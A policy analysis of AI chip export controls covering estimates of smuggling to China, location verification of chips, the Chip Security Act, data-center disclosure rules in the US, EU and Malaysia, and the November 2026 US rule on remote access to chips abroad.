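Supporters of upstream control can point out that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are only about 3% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. Buyers of smuggled chips also often paid a heavy markup. One trader in Epoch AI's list resold chips that had cost about $50 million for $103 million, and another resold $180 million of chips for $230 million. At such prices, Chinese developers get less computing power for their money than American ones.

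Critics can cite the same estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, which is about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the time, and roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. If the top of Epoch AI's range is correct, most of China's AI computing power is smuggled. If a single developer had received and connected all the servers that allegedly went to Company-1, it could have repeated the training run for Grok 4 in about 100 days using only those servers.

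There is little sign that one developer collected the diverted chips. Reports on resale mostly describe orders of a few hundred or a few thousand chips. Chips scattered among many buyers are more useful for running finished models than for training large ones.

Which percentage matters depends on what the controls are for. A 3% leak is small if the question is whether the United States and its allies still hold most of the world's computing power. But the American controls are meant to limit China, so China's stock is the better comparison. Controls that miss a third of that stock have a serious gap, even if China would have had far more without them.

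Smuggling to China at least kept pace with chip production even as enforcement increased. Epoch AI's median estimates are 159,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025, or about 3% and 4% of the computing power that chip companies sold in those years. Epoch AI notes that the recent disruption of several large networks may have reduced smuggling since.

### How a chip can prove where it is

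The Megaspeed inspection showed a weakness of site visits: an inspector sees one building on one day, and the servers can leave the next. Location verification would check the chips continually, over the network. In the version based on timing, it works like this:

1. During production, the manufacturer puts a secret cryptographic key in each chip and keeps a matching public key.
2. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
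3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server uses the public key to check the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Because the number is new each time, nobody can record a reply in advance. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers per second, and the delay includes the trip there and back. For a delay of 10 milliseconds:

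distance ≤ 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s / 2 = 1,000 km

A cheater can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because the reply can't arrive faster than the signal can travel. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fiber. If the answer arrives in 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Shenzhen. To allow for a radio link, which is faster than fiber, the calculation would have to use the full speed of light, 300,000 kilometers per second. A 10-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 1,500 kilometers of the server, instead of 1,000.

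Real networks are slower than this ideal because cables take detours, and routers and the signing step add delay. Every extra millisecond widens the circle by 100 kilometers, so the circle for a chip that is where it should be can still extend across a border. Using more servers narrows the possible area, because the chip must be where all their circles overlap. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is accurate enough to show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in.

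### Nvidia's software

Nvidia already has such a tool, Fleet Intelligence, a free program that runs on a data center's servers and sends Nvidia information about their processors. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses this information and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorized locations.

Nvidia introduced the tool in 2025 as an option. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, the company announced that it would make the tool mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed does. Nvidia also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. But it did not say when the requirement would take effect or which chips it would cover, as Voltgrid News notes. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs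 overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who fail to comply.

Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 processors. The company had sold roughly 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips by late 2025, so if the tool covers close to 100,000, that is less than 2% of them.

Coverage also differs between chip generations. Nvidia says on its product page that Fleet Intelligence supports Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Attestation is a signed report that a processor is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. For Hopper chips such as the H100, Nvidia has to rely on software running on a machine that the customer controls. The page doesn't list the older A100.

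This leaves out many of the chips smuggled so far. Epoch AI estimates that Hoppers and A100s made up all the chips smuggled in 2024 and about half of those smuggled in 2025, which comes to roughly two thirds of the 466,000 chips. Coverage should improve as Blackwell and Vera Rubin replace older chips in the market, but the older chips will stay in use for years.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make some form of checking a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. Under the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have one year from the bill becoming law to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible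 to verify whether the chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

The duty therefore depends more on when a chip moves than on its generation. It would apply to an older controlled chip if the owner sold it to someone in another country after the requirement took effect, but not to a new Blackwell server that had arrived in Malaysia a month before that date and stayed there. Because the world's stock of chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, the one-year deadline alone could leave a great many of them outside the law.

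The bill also doesn't necessarily make chips report their location. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chip as possible mechanisms, and the Commerce Department would choose. ZDNet Korea calls the bill light regulation, since it requires neither location tracking nor a remote off switch, and Commerce could waive parts of it to protect American competitiveness.

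Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the text provides only for "periodic" inspections, which could be announced in advance. The unopened boxes at Megaspeed's data center support this objection, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can have the servers in place that day.

The bill is now close to passing as part of the annual defense authorization act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include it. The final text was not yet public, and both houses still had to vote. Eastland describes the requirement as "location tracking or inventory monitoring," so Commerce would apparently keep its choice of method. The package also contains the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. The act's servicing restrictions are now milder,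 and ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not face an outright ban.

### Tampering, cost and trust

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this," but never put it in writing. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to questions about this, but the company's new requirement for neoclouds makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible.

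Tracking is less certain to work against a determined cheat. The timing test works only if the secret key is still inside the chip. If someone extracted the key and put it in a small computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer could answer every challenge while the processor ran in China. Voltgrid News relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place. Extracting keys from tens of thousands of processors would be much more work than relabeling boxes, but a state could fund the attempt.

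A smuggler can also disconnect the chips, which then stop responding to location checks, and the system's operator has to find out why. Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggested that up to 9% of chips may fail in a year. In a fleet of 100,000, that would be about 170 breakdowns a week, and a smuggler who took a few dozen chips a week could go unnoticed. Megaspeed's gap was 37% of the processors it had imported, far too many to explain as breakdowns. Location checks would have exposed a loss of that size within weeks.

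These follow-up visits are probably the main cost. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), and recent chips already contain the keys needed for attestation. But the system is only useful if someone investigates when chips go missing, and in Megaspeed's case the authorities took more than two years after opening an investigation to restrict the company.

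Trust is a problem for both buyers and the US government. A cloud company in Malaysia has to let an American supplier's software report on its data center, and Nvidia has not said whether American officials will see the data outside of audits. The US government would depend on a seller that profits from every shipment. The count of 86,000 at Megaspeed came from Nvidia's inventory, so the company's data can be useful, but no outside party has checked its figures for Fleet Intelligence.

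Even a perfect location-reporting system would show only where a chip is, not who uses it or for what. Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia appear to have served customers in China over the network. US rules generally allowed such use at the time, so Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate. The remote-access rule of November 2026 now restricts it. The 86,000 processors that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites, including any used by a developer in China, would have passed every location check.

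## What data-center operators must disclose in the United States, the European Union and Malaysia

As of early December 2026, neither US federal law nor the EU's main laws on AI and energy seem to require data-center operators to report their AI chips, although operators are the obvious source of information about who uses the chips and for what. Malaysia has only announced a law that would require such reporting.

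### The US duty of 2023 and its repeal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to creating a register of large AI data centers. Under its text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power to the government. A cluster counted as large if its machines were in one data center, had network links of over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

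It was unclear how many chips that meant. As Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out, the order did not say at what numerical precision to count operations. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones:

- 16-bit: 10^20 / 10^15 = 100,000 H100s
- 8-bit: 10^20 / (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 H100s

On the 16-bit reading, the duty probably covered no data center at all until xAI's Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100s in September 2024.

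Even a cluster just below the threshold, running at 40% utilization, could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The order also required developers to report any model trained with more computation than that, so the government would still have learned of such a run if the developer was honest. But Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the order specified no way to verify these reports.

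President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the duty to report clusters ended with it.

The order had also directed the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies, which the department proposed in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rules would apply to American companies that rent out computing infrastructure and to the foreign firms that resell it. For foreign customers only, these companies would have to establish each customer's identity and report any customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

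The proposal rests on two executive orders. The identity check comes from one Trump signed in January 2021, so it still has a legal basis. The duty to report training runs came from Biden's order and lost its basis when Trump revoked that order in 2025. Neither part seems to have become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, though the entry relies on a March 2025 copy of the text.

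No federal duty on domestic data centers appears to have replaced the old one. An executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers give the government early access to certain frontier models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing of models. The remote-access rule of November 2026 leads chip suppliers to keep records about data centers' customers, but only for data centers abroad. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, with about 700,000 H100-equivalents, would have been far above the 2023 threshold on either reading, but Amazon now seems to have no duty to report the site's chips to the federal government.

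### The EU's separate rules for models and for energy

The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that provide AI models. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation that includes the amount of computing used in training. If that amount exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk. The provider then has to notify the European Commission within two weeks, although it can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

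A training run at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 29 days on 10,000 H100s at 40% utilization. The threshold is a tenth of the one the United States set in 2023 and a fiftieth of the compute used to train Grok 4. The model's provider supplies all of this information, and the Act does not require the data center to confirm it. The duties also depend on where a company offers its model. A model trained in Malaysia and sold in Europe is covered, but a company that trains a model in a European data center and offers it only elsewhere may have no duties to the Commission.

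A European directive cited by Heim and colleagues covers data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. Their owners and operators must report figures such as installed power, energy consumption, data traffic and the amount of data stored. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10 kilowatts, so a site with only about 400 chips meets the threshold. The rule therefore reaches much smaller sites than the American order did, but it doesn't distinguish AI chips from the servers of a bank or a video service.

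The EU therefore collects one set of reports about models and another about data centers, and neither rule connects the two. A regulator could learn that a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and that a site in Finland uses 80 megawatts without learning whether the company ran that computation at that site.

### Malaysia's planned law

Malaysia has approved 117 data-center projects, of which 55 are operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that operators would have to disclose how many graphics processors (GPUs, the type of AI chip Nvidia sells) they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know where each site is, who operates it and which large cloud companies are behind it.

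Later in the month, Johari narrowed the plan so that operators will have to declare only GPUs under US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Malaysia's records would then depend on US decisions, and operators could stop declaring an older chip if the United States stopped controlling it. The limit makes sense for a law against smuggling, but it would give regulators an incomplete count if they wanted to know the country's total AI computing power.

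The government expects to put a data-center bill before parliament in 2027, so operators don't yet have to disclose anything under it.

Electricity figures are a weak check on the number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* gives the rated power of an H100 as 700 watts and that of a B200 as 1,000. A site whose processors draw 35 megawatts at full load could hold 50,000 H100s or 35,000 B200s, and the B200s would have 75% more computing power in total. Chips also rarely draw exactly their rated power, and cooling and other equipment add to the site's electricity use.

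Power records can still expose large discrepancies. Even at 700 watts each, the power draw of an H100, Megaspeed's 136,000 imported processors would use 95 megawatts, while the 86,000 that Nvidia found would use 60 megawatts. An official who compared imports with electricity use would have noticed the difference, though Megaspeed could have answered that the other chips had not been unpacked. Someone would have to count the chips on site to settle the matter. Johari did not say whether the law would provide for inspections or require operators to list serial numbers.

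### The duties compared

In the table, "partly required" means that a duty covers only some chips, sites or customers, or falls on someone other than the operator. In the last column, it means that an authority can check some of the information.

| Law | Who owns the chips | Where they are | Who the customers are | What is computed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, order of 2023 (revoked January 2025) | Partly required | Partly required | Not required | Partly required | Not required |
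| United States, federal law for domestic sites, December 2026 | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| European Union, AI Act and energy rules | Not required | Partly required | Not required | Partly required | Partly required |
| Malaysia, December 2026 | Not required | Partly required | Not required | Not required | Partly required |
| Malaysia, as announced | Partly required | Partly required | Partly required | Not required | Partly required |

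No law in the table fully requires any of the five items. The table marks computation as "partly required" under the American order and the AI Act because of reports by model developers. Malaysia's current entries are based on its export controls, which let officials check declared exports of AI chips.

### What a cloud company can see without reading customer data

Governments could ask for much more, because cloud companies already collect much of the relevant information to send bills and keep their machines running. Heim and colleagues interviewed six of these companies and examined the privacy policies of several. They found that a provider typically knows:

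- who the customer is, from names, billing addresses, payment details and the internet addresses used to log in
- how many chips of which type the customer rents, how the network connects them, and for how long
- how much power the servers draw and how much data they exchange
- in some cases, how busy each processor and its memory are

A customer can lie about the first item, for instance by using a front company, but lying about the second is nearly impossible because the provider has to set up the machines. Customers can disguise their power and network patterns, but only by using the chips less efficiently, which is expensive in a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

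Large training runs are easy to spot in such data. They keep tens of thousands of chips running at a fairly constant rate for weeks. The servers exchange updates to the model at regular intervals, while little data passes between the cluster and the internet. In a cluster that answers users' questions, the load rises and falls with demand, and the cluster constantly sends out replies.

Billing records alone give an upper limit on the size of a run. Heim and colleagues estimate that training with 10^26 operations takes around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, the number would be closer to 38,000. On either figure, very few customers rent enough chips for such a run, and a provider could ignore the rest.

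Telling apart the jobs of those few customers is harder. Researchers have trained software to recognize types of AI work from server measurements, and one such program was right 95% of the time. But those researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few kinds of machine, and real customers are more varied. Even 95% accuracy would be too low for automatic reports to a regulator. Suppose a cloud company handles 1,000 large jobs a year, 10 of them training runs that the law covers. A program that is wrong 5% of the time would flag nine or ten of those runs, along with about 50 jobs that the law doesn't cover. The company would need to question the customers before it reported anyone.

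The patterns also change as methods change. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers and learns from those that score well, so a single job combines training with the kind of work used to serve users. A provider that relied on the typical signature of 2024 could misclassify such a job.

None of these measurements show what a model is for. Training is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and chips do this in much the same way whether the numbers come from novels, computer code or the genomes of viruses. This was a problem for the 2023 order, which set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. With 1,000 H100s at 40% utilization, a run of that size takes about three days. A cloud company would see an ordinary job from a medium-sized customer and have no reason to suspect that it involved biology.

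To find out more, the provider would have to look at the customer's code and data, which its contracts normally forbid. Confidential computing might make this unnecessary. A protected area of the chip signs a statement about a job without revealing anything else, so a customer could prove, for example, that a run did not use a certain dataset. Recent Nvidia chips have such protected areas, but as of 2024 nobody had shown that the method worked for large training runs in ordinary commercial use.

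### Making cloud companies responsible for the checks

Heim and colleagues propose that governments give cloud companies a role like that of banks in the fight against money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft, keep records, verify what their largest customers say and cut off those who break the rules. For a frontier training run, the process would be roughly as follows:

1. The cloud company identifies which of its clusters are powerful enough to train a frontier model.
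2. It establishes who the customer is, including who ultimately owns or controls it.
3. The customer declares what it intends to do with the cluster.
4. The company compares the declaration with the billing, power and network data, and asks questions if they don't fit.
5. If it has reason to suspect a violation, it reports the customer to the government and can limit or end access.

The company could also refuse to start a large run until the developer proves that it has notified the authorities.

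This proposal addresses the weakness of upstream control, because a cloud company can withdraw access to a rented chip at any time, whether the chip is old or new. Ownership is also so concentrated that there are few companies to regulate.

Privacy concerns are limited when checks stay within one country, because the checks would concern a few large corporations and European privacy law mainly protects individuals. Reports across borders are more sensitive. A foreign government could use them to learn about a rival's AI projects, and European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could report to the government of the customer's own country, which would then share some of the information. This could work between allies, but the United States seems unlikely to rely on China to report on Chinese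 developers.

A more serious difficulty is that many developers own their chips. Google is its own cloud company, and Meta and xAI also train on their own machines. No independent company then stands between the developer and the government, and the people who would report a violation work for the firm that committed it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips, but partly from companies that have invested billions of dollars in them. For developers with their own data centers, Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers and possibly direct inspections. A regulator would carry out those inspections, so much of the frontier work would be overseen without a cloud company as intermediary.

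A customer could also split a training run among several providers so that each sees only a part, much as criminals split bank deposits to stay below the amount that triggers a report. Heim and colleagues argue that a threshold slightly above the computing used to train the largest existing models makes this impractical. Each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to be one of them.

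That reply depends on the threshold keeping up. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could split a similar run among five providers without exceeding 10^26 at any of them. Training at all five at once would be slow over long distances, but the developer could train at one for a few weeks and then move to the next. Copying the model and its training records for each move takes hours. Heim and colleagues anticipate this and recommend that providers also watch the rate of computing. A customer who rents 100,000 H100s for three weeks would then attract attention even if the total stayed below the threshold. The providers would still have to share information to discover that they had served the same customer, and competition law might restrict what they can tell each other.

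### Malaysia before and after the announcement

A disclosure duty in one country does little about a customer who can rent chips in another. Suppose a Chinese developer had rented a large cluster from Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, in 2024. Biden's order was still in force, but the proposed identity checks covered only American cloud companies and their resellers, and Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that rents out its own chips. The AI Act would have mattered only if the developer had offered its model in Europe.

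Malaysia had no disclosure requirement that would have filled the gap. In July 2025 it introduced rules on exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). Those rules apply when a chip leaves Malaysia, so an operator who kept its chips there and rented them out did not have to declare them. On 12 November 2026, Johari told reporters that if Speedmatrix had bought the chips for its own data centers, he could not see under which law to investigate it, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). By late November, however, Malaysian agencies were looking into the company.

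The government also had no details of operators' customers in China, so it could not tell which data centers the new American rule on remote access would affect. On 1 December Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked the United States for a list. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, customs officials want the list to monitor whether the equipment later leaves the country.

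If the law passes as announced, Malaysia will know how many controlled GPUs an operator has imported and for which site. The ministry also says that it will collect information about customers. This would make it much harder for 50,000 processors to go missing unnoticed. Three gaps would remain:

- **Existing chips.** Johari spoke of the chips that operators import. If the duty covers only imports after the law takes effect, the data centers already running could keep an undeclared stock.
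- **Tenants.** Some operators provide only the building, power and cooling, and their tenants bring their own chips. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told *The Star* that such operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing power. Johari has said that some tenants imported chips and later re-exported them, although he also said a few days later that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.
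- **Computation.** Nothing in the announcement would make an operator say whether a customer is training a model or running one.

Customers who dislike the law could also move to a neighboring country. Demand shifted this way after the United States restricted chip sales to China. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Some of that demand came from Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips but could still rent them nearby.

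To close such gaps, Heim and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies sell advanced chips only to countries that make their data centers keep records and check customers. Malaysia's 2025 export rules show that U.S. pressure can change another country's law, and a country that wants to keep building data centers has a strong reason to agree. But the threat to withhold new chips is weaker against a country that already has enough of them. The United States would also be asking other governments to impose disclosure duties that it no longer imposes on data centers at home.

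## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not legally buy H100s could often rent them in a nearby country. The chips stayed in Malaysia or Singapore, and the customer sent its code and data to them over the internet. BIS, the US export-control bureau, had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity this way, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter has to ship or transmit something, and a cloud company sends its customer no chip, software or technology.

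In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send an advanced chip to any country if the chip was "for an entity" headquartered in China. But as The National Law Review points out, the rule did not specify whether a chip was "for" a Chinese company that only rented it. Many companies assumed renting did not count, and built data centers in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on 16 November, treats renting out large amounts of computing power much like delivering chips. Because it is an interim final rule, it took effect on 19 November, before the public comment period ends on 19 January 2027. It applies even to data centers that already have their chips, but it gives the US less control over operators who were serving Chinese customers before its release.

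### When a data center needs a license

The rule targets companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Both are called restricted companies here. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a count of 22 embargoed countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

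Anyone who exports or re-exports an advanced AI chip, or transfers it within a foreign country, now needs a license if they know it is going to a data center that gives restricted companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips. BIS decides on applications case by case.

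The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" data centers, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips over several of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes linked data centers as sites whose network connections let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. The firm finds it unclear whether operators must also combine the capacity of separate customers. Three unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 300 H100s at one site would each be well below the limit, but their combined capacity would exceed it.

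According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control also extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. The rule would therefore cover a data center that rented 5,000 H100s to a Singaporean firm building a model for a Chinese client.

Sellers can't protect themselves by not asking about a data center's customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. Before shipping chips to a foreign data center, a seller has to find out how the operator checks its customers and whether anyone in a listed country owns or controls them. If the operator can't or won't answer, BIS presumes the seller knew of a restricted use, unless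 the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

The rule has one exclusion based on how the chips are used. Restricted companies can still rent any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products, services or content. The chips must be used for nothing else, and BIS must receive a report. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that systems with generative models don't qualify. This exclusion may be hard to enforce because recommender systems and chatbots put similar loads on the chips, so the operator might have to inspect the customer's software to tell them apart.

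### How much computing 12 million TPP allows

An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. The limit is therefore:

12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

These would fill 94 servers and draw a little under 1 megawatt before cooling. With newer chips, the same limit allows only about 300 B200s. At 40% utilization, 750 H100s running for a year, or about 31.5 million seconds, would perform:

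750 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

This amount of compute is roughly equal to the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but far below the frontier. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take 53 years on 750 H100s.

The limit applies to how much capacity a customer can use at one time, not to the total computation in a training run. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for a week can do about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP of training, and the data center needs a license. If the company rents 750 for a year, it can do four times as much training without the data center needing one.

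A fixed limit also allows more capability as methods improve. At the low end of the range that Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold every year. After three years, 10^25 FLOP would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^26 today, which is more than half of Grok 4's total. To compensate, BIS would have to keep lowering the limit.

A developer could also get around the limit by renting from several unconnected operators. Twenty such operators could each rent 750 H100s to the same Chinese developer, for a total of 15,000. The rule doesn't require the operators to tell each other about their customers. The developer would have trouble training one large model on chips spread over twenty sites, and if it connected the sites closely enough to try, BIS might treat them as linked. But it could use the chips to serve a finished model to its users or to train many small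 models.

### Sorting customers by nationality

Apart from the exclusion for recommender systems, the rule doesn't depend on what customers compute. A Chinese company can rent 800 H100s for weather forecasts only if the data center has a license. An American or French developer can rent 100,000 in the same building to train any kind of model, and the data-center control applies only if a restricted company is involved.

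Basing the rule on where a company is headquartered makes sense for a policy that aims to keep China behind in AI. It also makes the rule much easier to apply, since a company's headquarters is a matter of record, while the purpose of a training run is hard to determine even for the cloud company that hosts it. But the rule does little for a government that is worried about dangerous AI systems regardless of who builds them.

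A company's nationality can also change. If Chinese founders move their company's headquarters to Singapore and it has no parent company in China, it may fall outside the license requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. Sellers would still have to ask whether people in China own or control it, and Holland & Knight suspects that BIS wants control to count as well as formal ownership.

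The rule also appears to leave out data centers in the United States. Exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country require a license, and moving a chip between two American buildings is none of these. The identity checks that the US government proposed in 2024 have apparently not become law, so a Chinese company that can no longer rent these chips in Malaysia might still be able to rent them in Virginia.

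### Five countries, the UAE and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Advanced chips now need a license to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to change hands there, whoever the customer is. BIS judges the risk of diversion in these countries to be higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. When it reviews an application, BIS considers how good the country's own export controls are and how well its government cooperates on enforcement.

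Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The reports list the parties and their parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to the National Law Review. They give BIS a running record of the chips that American cloud companies install in the five countries. They don't cover who rents the chips afterwards, though the worldwide data-center control still applies to these companies.

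The United Arab Emirates is also covered, but separately and on easier terms. Law firms differ on how to classify it. Holland & Knight list it as a new license destination alongside the five, while Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts only five new countries and describes the rule as preserving favorable terms that the UAE received in July 2026. The official summary names only the five. Both firms' accounts agree that most advanced chips sent to the UAE need a license, unless the buyer and all end users are on a list of approved entities. BIS also presumes that it will approve applications for the UAE, and has no such presumption for Malaysia. The data-center control applies in the UAE as it does everywhere else.

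The rule also formally withdraws the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different terms. The Trump administration had declined to enforce the Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and US allies. The repeal removes the tiers, a program for approving trusted data centers in advance, and a control on exporting the weights (the numbers that training produces) of certain advanced models. Part of the older framework survives, including the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

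Under the Diffusion Rule, most decisions would have come before a chip left the supplier. Its replacement lets chips go to most countries without a license, but makes their later use depend on who the operator's customers are. It is an export control that also provides some downstream oversight.

### Chips that were installed before the rule

Whether the rule binds a chip that is already in a foreign data center depends mainly on when the restricted company started using it:

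| Situation | What the rule requires | Stated or likely consequence of having no license |
|---|---|---|
| New chips go to a data center that serves restricted companies above the limit | License before shipment | Ordinary export penalties |
| Chips are already installed, and such service begins after the rule | License before the service begins | Ordinary export penalties |
| Chips are already installed, and such service began before the rule | License by 17 February 2027 | "Future export restrictions" |
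| Restricted companies use no more than 12 million TPP | No license under the data-center control | None |

The Bureau of Industry and Security says that if a data center starts to provide significant computing power to restricted companies after the original export, the owner, the operator or whoever makes the transfer must obtain a license. The duty falls on whoever has the chips, even if they had no part in the original sale. In this case, the rule therefore governs installed chips directly and doesn't rely only on the threat of blocking the operator's next order.

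Summaries of the rule differ on existing service. The National Law Review writes only that operators need a license within 90 days to continue, which sounds as if those without one must stop. The rule requires them to obtain a license within that time "or face future export restrictions." That wording includes no fine for continuing and no order to switch off chips. The best reading is that an operator without a license on 17 February is in breach of the rule, but that BIS has committed itself only to restricting that operator's supply.

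Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that operators must have the license by the deadline and that applying isn't enough. The firm also notes that BIS did not explain how the 90-day provision fits with the main prohibition, which applies to transactions. BIS also did not say what happens to an operator who applies in November and is still waiting in February. The rule doesn't discuss operators who move more of their installed chips to an existing Chinese customer after 19 November, but this would seem to change the use of those chips and require a license at once.

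BIS now maintains that the 2023 rule on chips "for an entity" in China always covered chips if a restricted company remotely used more than half of their computing power. On this view, companies that shipped such chips to data centers without a license broke the law, and BIS advises them to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", with good reason, since BIS's published advice was that computing services were not exports, and it had given the industry little warning that it read the 2023 rule differently.

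BIS was more lenient in June 2026. Its guidance on sales to Chinese-owned companies abroad did not, "until further notice," require genuine data-center operators who followed the regulations to stop using chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). Installed chips could keep running while BIS tightened the conditions for new ones.

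The new rule can affect only part of the world's stock of AI chips. Countries other than the United States and China had about 18% of that stock at the end of 2025, or 3.6 million H100-equivalents, and most users there are presumably not restricted companies.

### How American law follows a chip after its sale

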